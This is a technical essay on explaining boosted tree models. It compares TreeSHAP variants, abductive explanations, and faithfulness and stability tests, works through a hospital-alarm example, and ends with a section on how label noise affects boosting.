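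The algorithm goes down every branch of a tree once, tracking at each node what proportion of all possible feature subsets would lead there. If a subset includes the feature tested at the node, the case follows the branch that matches its value for that feature. If not, the case goes down both branches, each weighted by its share of the training rows. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each subset size because the fraction in the Shapley formula depends on that size. When a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm removes the earlier entry before adding the new one. At each leaf, it uses the tallies to divide the leaf's contribution among the features on the path.

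The direct calculation takes on the order of T·L·2^M steps, where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and M the number of features. TreeSHAP takes on the order of T·L·D² steps, where D is the greatest depth. For 1,000 full trees of depth 10 and 100 features, TreeSHAP takes about 100 million steps instead of 10³⁶. Lundberg and colleagues report that it explains one prediction of a model this size in 0.08 seconds.

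### What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula does not specify v(S), and a tree needs some value for a feature that is supposed to be unknown. Lundberg and colleagues wanted v(S) to be the average output among cases that share the patient's values for the features in S. Their algorithm, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, approximates this average using the number of training rows on each branch. A later variant, interventional TreeSHAP, uses background data, the reference examples that define the average prediction. For each background case, it keeps the patient's values for the features in S, copies the other values from the background case, and runs the model on this mixture. It then averages the outputs.

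Suppose that 40% of patients on a lung ward have both fast breathing and an oxygen drop, 40% have neither, 10% have only fast breathing, and 10% have only an oxygen drop. Let x1 = 1 for fast breathing and x2 = 1 for an oxygen drop. A model outputs 1 only if x1 and x2 are both 1, and we want to explain its output for a patient with both signs. A tree can compute this function by testing either feature first and then testing the other if the first is 1.

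| Method | v, neither known | v, only x1 known | v, only x2 known | v, both known | SHAP value of x1 | SHAP value of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Path-dependent, x1 tested first | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, x2 tested first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

In the interventional row, when only a patient's fast breathing is known, her oxygen value is drawn from a random patient on the ward. Half of the patients have the oxygen drop, so the expected output is 0.5. It is also 0.5 when only the oxygen drop is known, so each sign gets ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.30.

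When x1 is at the root and only fast breathing is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP goes to the node that tests x2. Of the training rows at that node, 80% have an oxygen drop, so the expected output is 0.8. When only the oxygen drop is known, TreeSHAP sends half the weight from the root to the node for fast breathers, so the expected output is 0.5. The calculation therefore accounts for the correlation between the signs when only fast breathing is known, but not when only the oxygen drop is known. Fast breathing gets a value of 0.45 and the oxygen drop 0.15, and swapping the order of the tests swaps these values.

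The path-dependent variant is meant to approximate the true conditional averages. These are 0.8 in both middle columns and also lead to 0.30 for each sign, so the lopsided result is an artefact of the approximation. The two root splits would score equally well in training, so one extra patient in the data could reverse the explanation without changing any prediction.

### Implementation invariance

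A method is implementation invariant if any two models with the same output for every input get the same explanations. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves that path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks this property. The proof uses two trees that compute the same function and have nearly identical impurity after the first split, so a training algorithm would score them almost equally. Path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different feature first in each tree for at least 27% of the data, while the interventional values are the same for both trees. US lenders must tell the applicants they decline which factors mainly led to the decision. If a lender used path-dependent TreeSHAP to identify those factors, the reasons given to some applicants could depend on which of two equivalent trees the software built.

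Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that, when features are correlated, path-dependent values can fail to converge to the interventional ones even with unlimited data. The two variants agree when features are independent, but vital signs rarely are, since many illnesses disturb several of them together.

The mixtures behind interventional values may be unrealistic. In the lung-ward example, half of the fast breathers in the mixtures have no oxygen drop, compared with only a fifth of real ones. With many correlated features, some mixtures could describe patients who cannot exist, and the model's output for them may be arbitrary. Conditional averages avoid such mixtures, but they are hard to estimate and, as Filom and colleagues point out, can credit a feature that the model never uses. If heart rate rises with breathing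 rate, for example, heart rate could get a share of the alarm's score without being an input. This would mislead someone checking the alarm, though it might be acceptable for studying the patients.

The SHAP variant a team gets depends on its software. According to Liu and colleagues, the SHAP functions in XGBoost and LightGBM are path-dependent. Laberge and Pequignot note that the SHAP library uses the interventional variant by default if the user supplies background data. A report that says only "SHAP values" therefore omits which variant was used, which a reviewer needs to know.

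Computing time used to be an argument for the path-dependent variant. Interventional TreeSHAP takes on the order of T·L·B steps per prediction, where B is the number of background cases, and Filom and colleagues cite a recommendation in its documentation to use between 100 and 1,000 cases. A small sample adds random error. With 100 background cases drawn at random from a large population with the same mix of breathing rates as the earlier ward of 100 patients, the SHAP value of the breathing rate R in the patient alarm would have a standard error of about 0.07. This is small next to the value of 2.13 for a patient with R = 32, but it could reverse the ranking of two features with similar values.

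Newer algorithms have greatly reduced the computing time. The algorithm in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) processes the patients and the background data separately, then combines the results. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background cases in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best earlier method.

CatBoost models allow another shortcut because all nodes at the same level of a tree apply the same test. In the lung-ward example, such a tree would have four leaves, one for each combination of signs, and their training counts would show that half the patients have an oxygen drop. The ordinary tree with x1 at the root puts everyone with slow breathing in one leaf, so its counts can't give that proportion. Filom and colleagues use the leaf counts to compute interventional values for CatBoost from the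 entire training set, without separate background data.

### What SHAP adds for stumps and for pairs

For a sum of stumps, both variants give the same attributions if the background data are the training data. A stump's output depends only on the one feature it tests. In both variants, the expected output is the stump's average over the training rows before that feature is known, and its actual output afterward. The feature therefore gets the stump's output minus its average. Adding these differences for all stumps that test a feature gives the feature's shape function at the patient's value, minus the function's mean.

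For the patient with R = 32 and an oxygen drop D of 5, the SHAP values are therefore the same centred contributions as before, 2.13 for R and 1.08 for D, added to a baseline of −2.21. Anyone can read these values from the curves, so running TreeSHAP on a stump model produces a chart but no new information.

Changing the background data changes what the values explain. Laberge and Pequignot describe interventional SHAP values as a way to explain why a model rates person A higher than person B. Suppose person B has R = 26 and D = 5 and is the only background case. Our patient's score of 1.0 is 0.9 above B's, and R gets all of that difference. D gets zero because both patients have the same oxygen drop. A team must therefore choose its background data deliberately and keep them up to date.

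When the trees contain interactions, SHAP values combine effects that a reader may want to see separately. Liu and colleagues show that a feature's SHAP value is the sum of its own effect, half of each pairwise interaction it takes part in, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. In one of their examples, the expected output is 5 when nothing is known, 10 when only the first feature is known, 3 when only the second is known, and 12 when both are. The second feature lowers the output by 2 on its own, and its interaction with the first adds 4. Its SHAP value is therefore −2 + 4/2 = 0, and someone looking at a chart of SHAP values would conclude that the feature did nothing.

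Liu and colleagues recommend computing all the separate effects, and their algorithm does this quickly for trees that are not too deep. Lundberg and colleagues propose SHAP interaction values, which show each pair's share separately and take about M times as long to compute as ordinary SHAP values. Neither method is necessary for an EBM, because its curves and tables already show the separate effects.

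### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be irreducible, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, write such explanations as rules of the form "if these features have these values, the prediction is c". A feature is relevant if it appears in at least one abductive explanation of the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. A contrastive explanation is an irreducible set of features that could change the prediction if they were free to vary while the rest stayed fixed.

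The alarm sounds only if R is above 24 and D is above 4. For the patient with R = 32 and D = 5, the only abductive explanation is {R, D}, since neither value alone guarantees an alarm. A second patient has R = 32 and D = 2, which gives a score of −0.2 and no alarm. With D = 2, the score cannot rise above −0.2 at any breathing rate, so {D} is an abductive explanation. R = 32 alone does not rule out an alarm, because a larger oxygen drop would set it off. {D} is therefore the only abductive explanation, and R is irrelevant to this prediction.

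A logic solver can check whether the chosen feature values are sufficient for the prediction, even when the ensemble is too large to check by hand. The software translates each threshold into a yes-or-no variable and adds constraints that tie each tree's output to the leaf the input reaches. The solver then searches for an input that keeps the chosen values but yields a different prediction. If no such input exists, the chosen features are sufficient.

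To find an irreducible set, one can start with all features fixed and release them one at a time. For the second patient, the solver first looks for a breathing rate that would set off the alarm at D = 2 and finds none, so R stays free. When D is released as well, the solver finds that R = 32 and D = 5 set off the alarm, so D has to stay fixed. This procedure needs only one query per feature. When a prediction has several abductive explanations, the order in which features are released can affect which one is found. That explanation may not have the fewest features, and finding one that does takes a further search.

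Iser (2024) notes in *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* that computing an abductive explanation for a tree ensemble is NP-hard. No known algorithm is fast in every case, and the time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. In practice, the computation is often faster than this worst case. Iser reports that two solver-based explainers for tree ensembles ran faster than Anchor, a popular method that estimates sufficient conditions by sampling. Vidal and Ferry (2026) say in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that leading solvers for mixed-integer programs, a common class of NP-hard problems, have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. A hospital would still have to time the method on its own model, and it should expect some predictions to take much longer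 than others.

The guarantee also makes explanations longer, because it covers every combination of the free features, including combinations that no patient will ever have. If even one of these unrealistic combinations would change the prediction, the explanation needs another feature to exclude it. A prediction can also have a very large number of abductive explanations, and Iser considers the problem of choosing among them understudied.

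### Do Shapley values rank the wrong features?

For the second patient, with R = 32 and D = 2, the SHAP values of the score are +2.13 for R and −0.12 for D, so R, the irrelevant feature, has by far the larger magnitude. The two methods conflict partly because they explain different outputs. The SHAP values explain the score, which fast breathing has raised from −2.21 almost to the alarm level, while the abductive explanation concerns the decision not to raise an alarm. Interventional SHAP values for that decision, coded as 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm, are +0.025 for R and −0.075 for D. D now has the larger magnitude, as it should, but R's value is still not zero.

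Shapley values can still rank features in the wrong order when they explain the decision. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) constructs functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. We can think of one of these functions, which has four inputs, as a fault detector that reports a fault if the machine is switched on and exactly one of three sensors is silent. When the machine is on and all three sensors respond, the output is "no fault". The three responses guarantee this output whether or not the machine is on, and no two of them do, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, against −0.12 for each sensor.

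In another example, a switch determines which of two sensors the output copies. When both sensors and the switch are at 1, the switch is relevant because its position and the selected sensor's reading together guarantee the output, but its Shapley value is exactly zero. Anyone using Shapley values to decide what to inspect would ignore the switch here and inspect it first in the fault detector.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that examples of each kind exist for arbitrarily many features. In their earlier paper, they searched through small functions by computer and described such problems as not at all uncommon. They conclude that Shapley values are an unsuitable foundation for feature importance. Iser cites their analysis as evidence that the values can mislead. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, did not accept the later paper in 2023, and they encourage people to read the public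 reviews.

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the fault detector's switch can affect the output. If one sensor were silent, switching the machine off would change the output from "fault" to "no fault". Shapley's zero condition applies only to features that never change the output, so the value of 0.17 violates none of his conditions. The value is positive because learning that the machine is on makes a fault more likely, and the sensor readings then rule it out. Logical relevance depends only on what could guarantee or change this one prediction.

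The example also depends on how often each input occurs. Huang and Marques-Silva treat all combinations as equally common, so the machine is off half the time. If it were on 90% of the time, and nothing else changed, the switch's value would fall to 0.03 while each sensor's stayed at −0.12. The ranking becomes correct once the machine is on more than about 65% of the time, so realistic background data can correct it. The switch's value still stays above zero unless the machine is always on.

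How often such cases occur is still unclear. The proof guarantees that a relevant feature gets zero for some prediction in at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion functions with five inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva call their bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be far higher, and they leave the frequency to future work. Boosted ensembles also have numerical inputs and correlated features, which the proofs do not cover.

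These replies defend the arithmetic better than the way people use it. A chart that ranks features by "importance" may lead a doctor to think that the top feature is the reason for the decision, which would be wrong for the second patient. Huang and Marques-Silva are right to object to that reading, but their results do not show that SHAP values are wrong as a measure of how far each feature moved the score from a stated average.

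### Matching the method to the question

For the second patient, whose score is −0.2, someone at the hospital might want to know any of the following:

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which features move scores most across the ward? | Average size of SHAP values | R 0.46, D 0.22 |
| Why is her score above the ward's average? | Interventional SHAP, ward as background | R +2.13, D −0.12 |
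| Why is it above that of a patient with R = 20 and D = 2? | Interventional SHAP, that patient as background | R +2.4, D 0 |
| What guarantees that the alarm stays silent? | Abductive explanation | D = 2 |
| What would have to change for it to sound? | Contrastive explanation | D, to above 4 |

A nurse deciding whether to trust the absence of an alarm needs the last two rows, because a loose oxygen sensor could be hiding a larger drop. An engineer who thinks the scores are too high needs the second row. The table omits gain because it cannot explain a single patient's prediction and is unreliable for comparing features across the ward. When features are correlated, path-dependent SHAP values don't correspond to a clear question either, because they partly reflect the order of the tests in the trees.

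All five answers explain the alarm, though doctors may be tempted to treat them as facts about the patient. Liu and colleagues distinguish between using an explanation to understand a model and using it to learn how the inputs relate to the outcome. The second use requires further assumptions, such as independent features or a known form for the relationship. A SHAP value of +2.13 for breathing rate is not evidence that slowing the patient's breathing would lower her risk.

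## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values exactly, but people mostly use them to rank features, for example with breathing rate first and the oxygen drop second. This ranking implies that the alarm depends more on breathing than on oxygen. A hospital can check this on its own model by changing the top-ranked features and seeing how far the output moves, or by removing them and training a new model. It can also retrain the model with a new random seed and see whether the ranking stays the same.

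### Changing the top-ranked features

The quickest test is to change the values of the top-ranked features and measure how far the model's output moves. The tester should also change randomly chosen features for comparison, because large changes to almost any inputs move the output somewhat. If changing the top three features moves the output no further than changing three random ones, the ranking has failed the test.

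One common measure of faithfulness is the prediction gap on important feature perturbation, or PGI. The tester adds random noise to the k top-ranked features many times and averages the absolute change in the prediction, then averages the results over every k from 1 to the total number of features. Gajewski, Karczmarz and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models*, square each change instead and call the measure PGI squared. Like taking absolute values, squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also makes it possible to compute the average exactly for a tree ensemble, without random draws.

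The calculation works because the prediction is a sum of leaf values, so its square is a sum over pairs of leaves. For each pair, the algorithm computes the probability that the noisy case lands in both leaves. Each leaf corresponds to an interval for every feature tested on the way to it. Because the noise is independent for each feature, the algorithm can multiply the probabilities that each feature falls where the two leaves' intervals overlap. The running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. An ensemble of 200 trees of depth 4 has up to 6,200 nodes, or about 38 million pairs. In tests on wine quality and Californian house prices, random sampling with the same computing time typically had a normalised average error between 0.02 and 0.3.

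Even an exact answer depends on how much noise the tester adds. For the patient with R = 32 and D = 5, noise with a standard deviation of 2 points on D lowers her oxygen drop to 4 or less in 31% of draws. Her score then falls by 1.2, so the average squared change is 0.44. Noise of 4 breaths per minute on R gives 0.36. Oxygen therefore ranks above breathing, and a SHAP ranking with breathing first looks wrong. With twice as much noise on both, the figures are 1.11 for breathing and 0.58 for oxygen, and the same SHAP ranking looks right. For a patient with R = 45, the smaller noise almost never moves R across a threshold, so breathing would seem not to matter even though it adds 2.13 to her score.

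Adding noise to each feature separately can create inputs that never occur, as interventional SHAP can when it mixes values from different patients. Replacing features with their averages, another common method, has the same problem, because the average of a yes-or-no feature may be 0.3, a value no patient has.

### A flat fidelity curve

In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) tested explanations by replacing top-ranked features with averages. They used 253 records with 83 features to classify regions of Madagascar into four levels of chronic malnutrition. XGBoost reached an AUC of 0.992 on test data, although one level had only three records in the whole dataset. They scored fidelity as one minus the relative change in the model's output. XGBoost with SHAP scored 0.620 whether they replaced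 the top 3, 5, 10, 41 or 82 features, which is hard to interpret. Results were almost identical with LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. For a random forest with SHAP, the score fell from 0.858 to 0.757 as they replaced more features.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat curve to overconfidence. They argue that when a model's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, removing features shifts them by a roughly constant fraction, so the score can't be used to distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. The curve may also be flat because the model relies almost entirely on the top three features. Replacing 82 of 83 features removes almost all of the original record, so if replacing three has the same effect, the other 79 probably add little and SHAP found the right three. Replacing three random features would have helped decide between these interpretations,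 but the audit included no random comparison.

The printed formula also contradicts the text. It gives a high score when replacing the top features changes little, but the team interprets a high score as a sign that those features matter. They then average this fidelity score with a stability score to get a "Trust Score", which therefore rewards explanations whose top features hardly affect the output. The stability score is also flawed, because an explanation that is always zero counts as perfectly stable, and TreeSHAP gave every feature a value of zero for some records where XGBoost was nearly certain.

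For a very confident model, it helps to measure changes in the log-odds score instead of the probability. If removing a feature lowers the score from 8 to 5, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993, so the feature seems unimportant.

### Removing features and retraining

A tester can avoid giving the model unfamiliar inputs by deleting the top-ranked features from the training data as well and training a new model without them. The loss of accuracy on held-out cases then reflects only the missing information. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, using two sets of records from ASSISTments, an online tutoring platform. Their XGBoost model used 13 features to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly. They ranked the features on one group of students and measured accuracy on another.

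Besides SHAP, they tested rankings by gain and by permutation importance, which is the loss of accuracy when someone shuffles a feature's values among the cases. With all 13 features, the AUC on the 2012 records was 0.777. After removal and retraining it was:

| Features removed | Top by SHAP | Top by gain | Top by permutation | Random (average of ten draws) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
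| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

Removing the top SHAP features reduced performance more than random removal at every step, on both sets of records. The other two rankings did about as well, so the test supports using a sensible ranking more than using SHAP in particular. Gain failed once, on the 2009 records, where removing its top feature left an AUC of 0.784, slightly higher than the 0.780 after removing a random one.

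Deleting a feature and retraining produces a different model, so this test measures whether other features can replace the lost information. If a hospital deletes the breathing rate from its alarm's inputs but keeps the heart rate, the retrained alarm can use the heart rate and may be almost as accurate, even though the original alarm relied on the breathing rate. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the explanation of the original model was wrong.

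Removing related features together reduces this problem. When Padi and colleagues removed both features that describe how hard a question is, the AUC on the 2012 records fell by 0.056. Removing three features about the student's place in the sequence of questions and sessions lowered it by only 0.001. Two of those three had a correlation of 0.92, so removing just one would have shown very little.

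The removal test also failed at first, which led the team to a mistake in the data. In an early version, one of the difficulty features leaked each training row's own answer. The trees memorised it, the AUC on new students dropped from about 0.77 to 0.63, and the feature received 36% of the total SHAP importance. Duplicated rows in the 2009 records leaked answers in a similar way. Before the team removed the duplicates, the AUC rose from 0.805 with one top feature removed to 0.817 with two. If accuracy improves when supposedly important features are removed, a team should look for leaks.

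### Retraining with new seeds

To test stability, a team keeps all the features, trains the model several times and compares how the explanations rank them. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Padi and colleagues found correlations of 0.989 or more when they compared rankings from different splits of the students, from different seeds, and from the path-dependent and interventional variants of TreeSHAP.

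These figures partly reflect favourable conditions. The study had hundreds of thousands of answers or more, and most of its 13 features clearly differed in importance. The two features with a correlation of 0.92 ranked ninth and thirteenth on the 2012 records. The seeds only changed which students were in the training data. XGBoost used every row and every feature for each tree, so training itself involved no randomness. A team that changes only the seed with these settings would get the same model each time and could mistake this for a stable explanation. It needs to draw random rows or features for each tree, or vary the training data.

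Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, found much less stable rankings on the Wisconsin breast cancer data. The dataset has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, and 21 pairs have a correlation above 0.9, because radius, perimeter and area all describe size. Following a common workflow, they trained 30 XGBoost models with different settings, kept the best, and ranked its features by SHAP. Over 50 repeats on the same data, the average correlation between rankings was 0.376. The winning settings could differ between repeats, so changing only the seed would probably alter the rankings less.

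Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts. The two re-arrest models with nearly the same AUC but different curves for race are an example. Caraker and colleagues cite peer-reviewed work on the effect, including Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), which shows that a feature's importance can vary widely among near-optimal models, and Chen, Cheng and Jin (2024), which analyses the effect in gradient boosting.

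### First-mover bias

Caraker and colleagues think that boosting makes the problem worse. Suppose breathing rate and heart rate carry much the same signal, and the first tree happens to split on breathing rate. This removes part of the shared signal, so heart rate is less useful to the next tree. The first split is also only a rough step, and the errors it leaves vary with breathing rate, so more splits on breathing rate correct them best. Later trees therefore keep splitting on whichever feature was used first, which Caraker and colleagues call first-mover bias.

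In a second paper, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) estimate the size of the bias. If two features have correlation r, knowing the first leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the second's variance unexplained. They assume that in every later tree the first feature competes for splits using its full signal and the second using only this remainder. The first feature then gets 1/(1 − r²) times as many splits as the second. They also assume that importance is proportional to the number of splits, so the first feature's importance is too high by the same factor, 5.3 at r = 0.9.

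The first assumption is doubtful, since earlier trees have already used up much of the first feature's signal. Caraker and colleagues correct for part of this. A single split captures at most 2/π, or 64%, of the variance of a normally distributed feature, so for stumps they replace r² with 0.64r². This gives about 2.1 at r = 0.9. They also counted the splits in XGBoost models trained on synthetic data:

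| Ratio of splits | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, 1/(1 − r²) | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Formula corrected for stumps | 1.06 | 2.07 |
| Measured, stumps | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Measured, depth 3 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Measured, depth 6 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Measured, depth 10 | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The corrected formula comes close to the observed imbalance for stumps at high correlation. At depth 3 the imbalance is small at any correlation, perhaps because each tree can split on several of the related features. At depths 6 and 10 most of the imbalance is already present at r = 0.3, so correlation can explain only a small part of it. Caraker and colleagues call their formulas order-of-magnitude predictions, but the uncorrected one seems less accurate than that at depth 3.

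The first paper has more direct evidence for the mechanism. In groups of five equally important features with r = 0.9, the top-ranked feature's share of the importance grew steadily as a single model gained trees. The share stayed flat when independently trained models with the same total number of trees were averaged.

### Averaging SHAP values over models

Chance partly determines which feature ranks first, so averaging SHAP values over independent models should even out the differences. Caraker and colleagues compared two ways to do this. The simple one trains 30 models with the same settings and different seeds. The other, DASH, trains 200 models with random settings and limits each tree to 10% to 50% of the features. It discards the less accurate models, selects up to 30 that differ most in how they use the features, and averages their SHAP values. The table gives the average correlation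 between feature rankings from repeated runs.

| Data | One tuned model | One very large model | 30 seeds averaged | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, r = 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Synthetic, r = 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | – | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.721 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Californian house prices | 0.969 | – | 0.977 | 0.978 |

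The small differences in correlation over all 50 synthetic features understate how much the top of the list changes. At r = 0.9, the average overlap between top-five lists was about 0.55 for one tuned model and 0.86 for DASH. On the house-price data, which have only eight features and weaker correlations, DASH's advantage over one tuned model was not statistically significant.

Most of the very large model's disadvantage in stability must have a cause other than first-mover bias, although Caraker and colleagues see this model, with about 15,000 trees, as strong evidence for that bias. It was already the least stable method when the features were uncorrelated, and it trailed the tuned model by almost as much at r = 0 (0.017) as at r = 0.9 (0.020). Its predictions were also clearly worse, which suggests overfitting. The success of averaging doesn't identify the cause either, since the average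 of 30 noisy measurements is steadier than one whatever the source of the noise.

An averaged explanation may also fail to describe the model in use. Of the two alarms in the earlier example, only one used heart rate. Their contributions average 1.6 for breathing, 0.4 for heart rate and 1.0 for oxygen, which matches neither alarm. These averages exactly describe a third alarm that averages the two scores, because the SHAP values for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's SHAP values if the background data are the same. A hospital that wants a stable and faithful explanation could therefore use the averaged model itself. Caraker and colleagues instead recommend keeping the single model and checking its explanation against the averaged one.

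Caraker and colleagues cite Paillard, Chen and Bhatt (2025), who advise computing SHAP values from one large ensemble instead of averaging, because one ensemble provides a single consistent explanation.

### The attribution impossibility result

Caraker and colleagues also argue that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated). A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the first is more important in the model. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

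Suppose one seed produces an alarm that relies more on breathing than on heart rate, and another seed produces an alarm that does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both alarms. A ranking that is both complete and stable is therefore unfaithful to one of the alarms.

The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such alarms exist. Caraker and colleagues justify it by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model, and training should find either one equally often. Two retrained models would then rank the features differently half of the time. Real features are rarely interchangeable, though. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and two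 retrained models rank them differently 48% of the time. Mean area and mean concave points are also highly correlated, at 0.82, but they differ enough in importance that their order changes only 2% of the time.

The definition of stability is strict. It requires one ranking for all models, even those that use the features differently, so some conflict with faithfulness is unavoidable. It also treats a swap between two almost equally important features as a full failure. In an explainable boosting machine, correlated features share their effect, so two of them could swap ranks while their contributions hardly change.

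The proofs were checked in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Lean can confirm that the results follow from the axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies those axioms. The axioms include the formulas for the number of splits, although the impossibility proof doesn't use these formulas.

Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and consider this an underestimate, because their survey could easily miss moderate instability. The figure counts whole datasets, so most rankings within an unstable dataset may still be sound. In the breast cancer data, 37% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. That share fell to 23% when the team used the same test cases for every model. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

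### Reporting ties

The practical solution is to give up completeness and report a tie when the order of two features remains uncertain after retraining. Caraker and colleagues suggest training five models and dividing the average difference in importance between the two features by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, they treat the order as unreliable. Suppose the importance of breathing minus that of heart rate is 0.30, −0.10, 0.20, −0.20 and 0.05 in the five models. The average is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.09, giving 0.54, so the two features tie. With only five models, the usual t-test threshold of 2.78 would be safer.

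A pair that passes has a reliable order on average, but a single model may still reverse it. By the paper's formula, if the result is exactly 1.96 with 25 models, about 35% of individual models have the opposite order. Counting how many retrained models reverse the pair is more informative when a single model is in use.

Some pairs of features need averages over many models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Caraker and colleagues report no disagreement with averages of 50, but they trained only 50 models, so they may have had just one average and nothing to compare it with. Their formula suggests that it would take about 120 models to reduce the rate to 5%.

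All these experiments concern rankings over a whole dataset. Padi and colleagues warn that a stable overall ranking does not make the explanation for one student reliable, and the same applies to one patient. The hospital can retrain the alarm and compare the explanations for individual patients. If retraining shifts credit between related features, the hospital can report their combined contribution. For the patient with R = 32 and D = 5, both versions of the alarm give +2.0 for breathing and heart rate together and +1.0 for oxygen.

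## Measuring the damage from noisy labels and noisy measurements

An explanation can match a model exactly and stay the same after retraining, yet describe a wrong prediction. Label noise and measurement noise are two common causes of wrong predictions. Wrong training labels change the trees, so they can affect every later patient, while a bad reading at the bedside affects only that patient's score.

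### How a wrong label gains weight

Suppose a hospital trains AdaBoost on 1,000 patients, ten of whom have the wrong outcome recorded, and the early trees all disagree with those ten labels. If every tree has a weighted error of 0.3, each round multiplies the weight of a misclassified patient by 1/(2 × 0.3), or 1.67. The ten patients' share of the total weight rises from 1% to 13% after five rounds and 36% after seven. A tree that still disagrees with all ten labels then has a weighted error of at least 0.36, so the algorithm can often get a lower error with a tree that agrees with some of them.

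AdaBoost shifts weight onto misclassified cases faster when there are more classes. *GAdaBoost* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SAMME, a widely used version of AdaBoost for more than two classes. Under SAMME's formula, the cases that one tree misclassifies carry three quarters of the weight in the next round if there are four classes, compared with half if there are two.

With the logistic loss, a mislabelled patient's relative influence still grows as the model improves, but more slowly than with the exponential loss. On the log-odds scale, a patient's influence on the next tree is y − p, the recorded outcome minus the predicted probability. This never exceeds 1 in size, but it shrinks for the other patients as the model improves. If the model gives most patients a probability of 0.95 for their recorded outcome and a mislabelled patient 0.05, the mislabelled patient counts 19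 times as much as a typical one. With the same scores, the exponential loss would make the ratio 19², or 361.

Researchers noticed the problem in the 1990s. Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, compared boosting with bagging, which trains each tree on its own random draw of the training cases and gives all trees an equal vote. Unlike boosting, bagging does not give more weight to cases that earlier trees got wrong. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, cite Dietterich's work among the evidence that AdaBoost can do poorly on noisy data. The usual explanation was AdaBoost's exponential reweighting, and Long and Servedio asked whether a gentler loss would be enough to solve the problem.

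### A dataset that defeats convex losses

Long and Servedio's theorem covers every loss that is a smooth, convex, nonincreasing function of yf, has a negative slope at yf = 0, and approaches zero as yf grows. The exponential and logistic losses qualify, as does the loss of MadaBoost, a modified AdaBoost that *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists alongside them. For any such loss and any noise rate below 50%, they construct a dataset that a booster can learn perfectly from clean labels. Randomly flipping the training labels at that rate makes the same booster misclassify half of the examples.

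The dataset has four examples, all positive, with two numerical inputs. The model is a weighted sum of the inputs without an intercept. The first input alone classifies every example correctly. With logistic loss and 10% noise, one version of the dataset works out as follows:

| Example | Copies | x1 | x2 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Penaliser | 2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
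| Puller | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Training gives x1 a weight of 2.45 and x2 a weight of 9.26. A larger weight on x1 would increase the loss because one in ten copies of the large-margin example has a flipped label, and a confident score makes the loss on those copies large. At 2.45, x1 adds only 0.05 to the score of each other example. Raising the weight on x2 raises the puller's score five times as much as it lowers each penaliser's, and there are only two penalisers, so the loss keeps falling even after both penalisers' scores have dropped below zero. In Long and Servedio's terms, the booster makes many "cheap" errors to avoid a few "expensive" ones.

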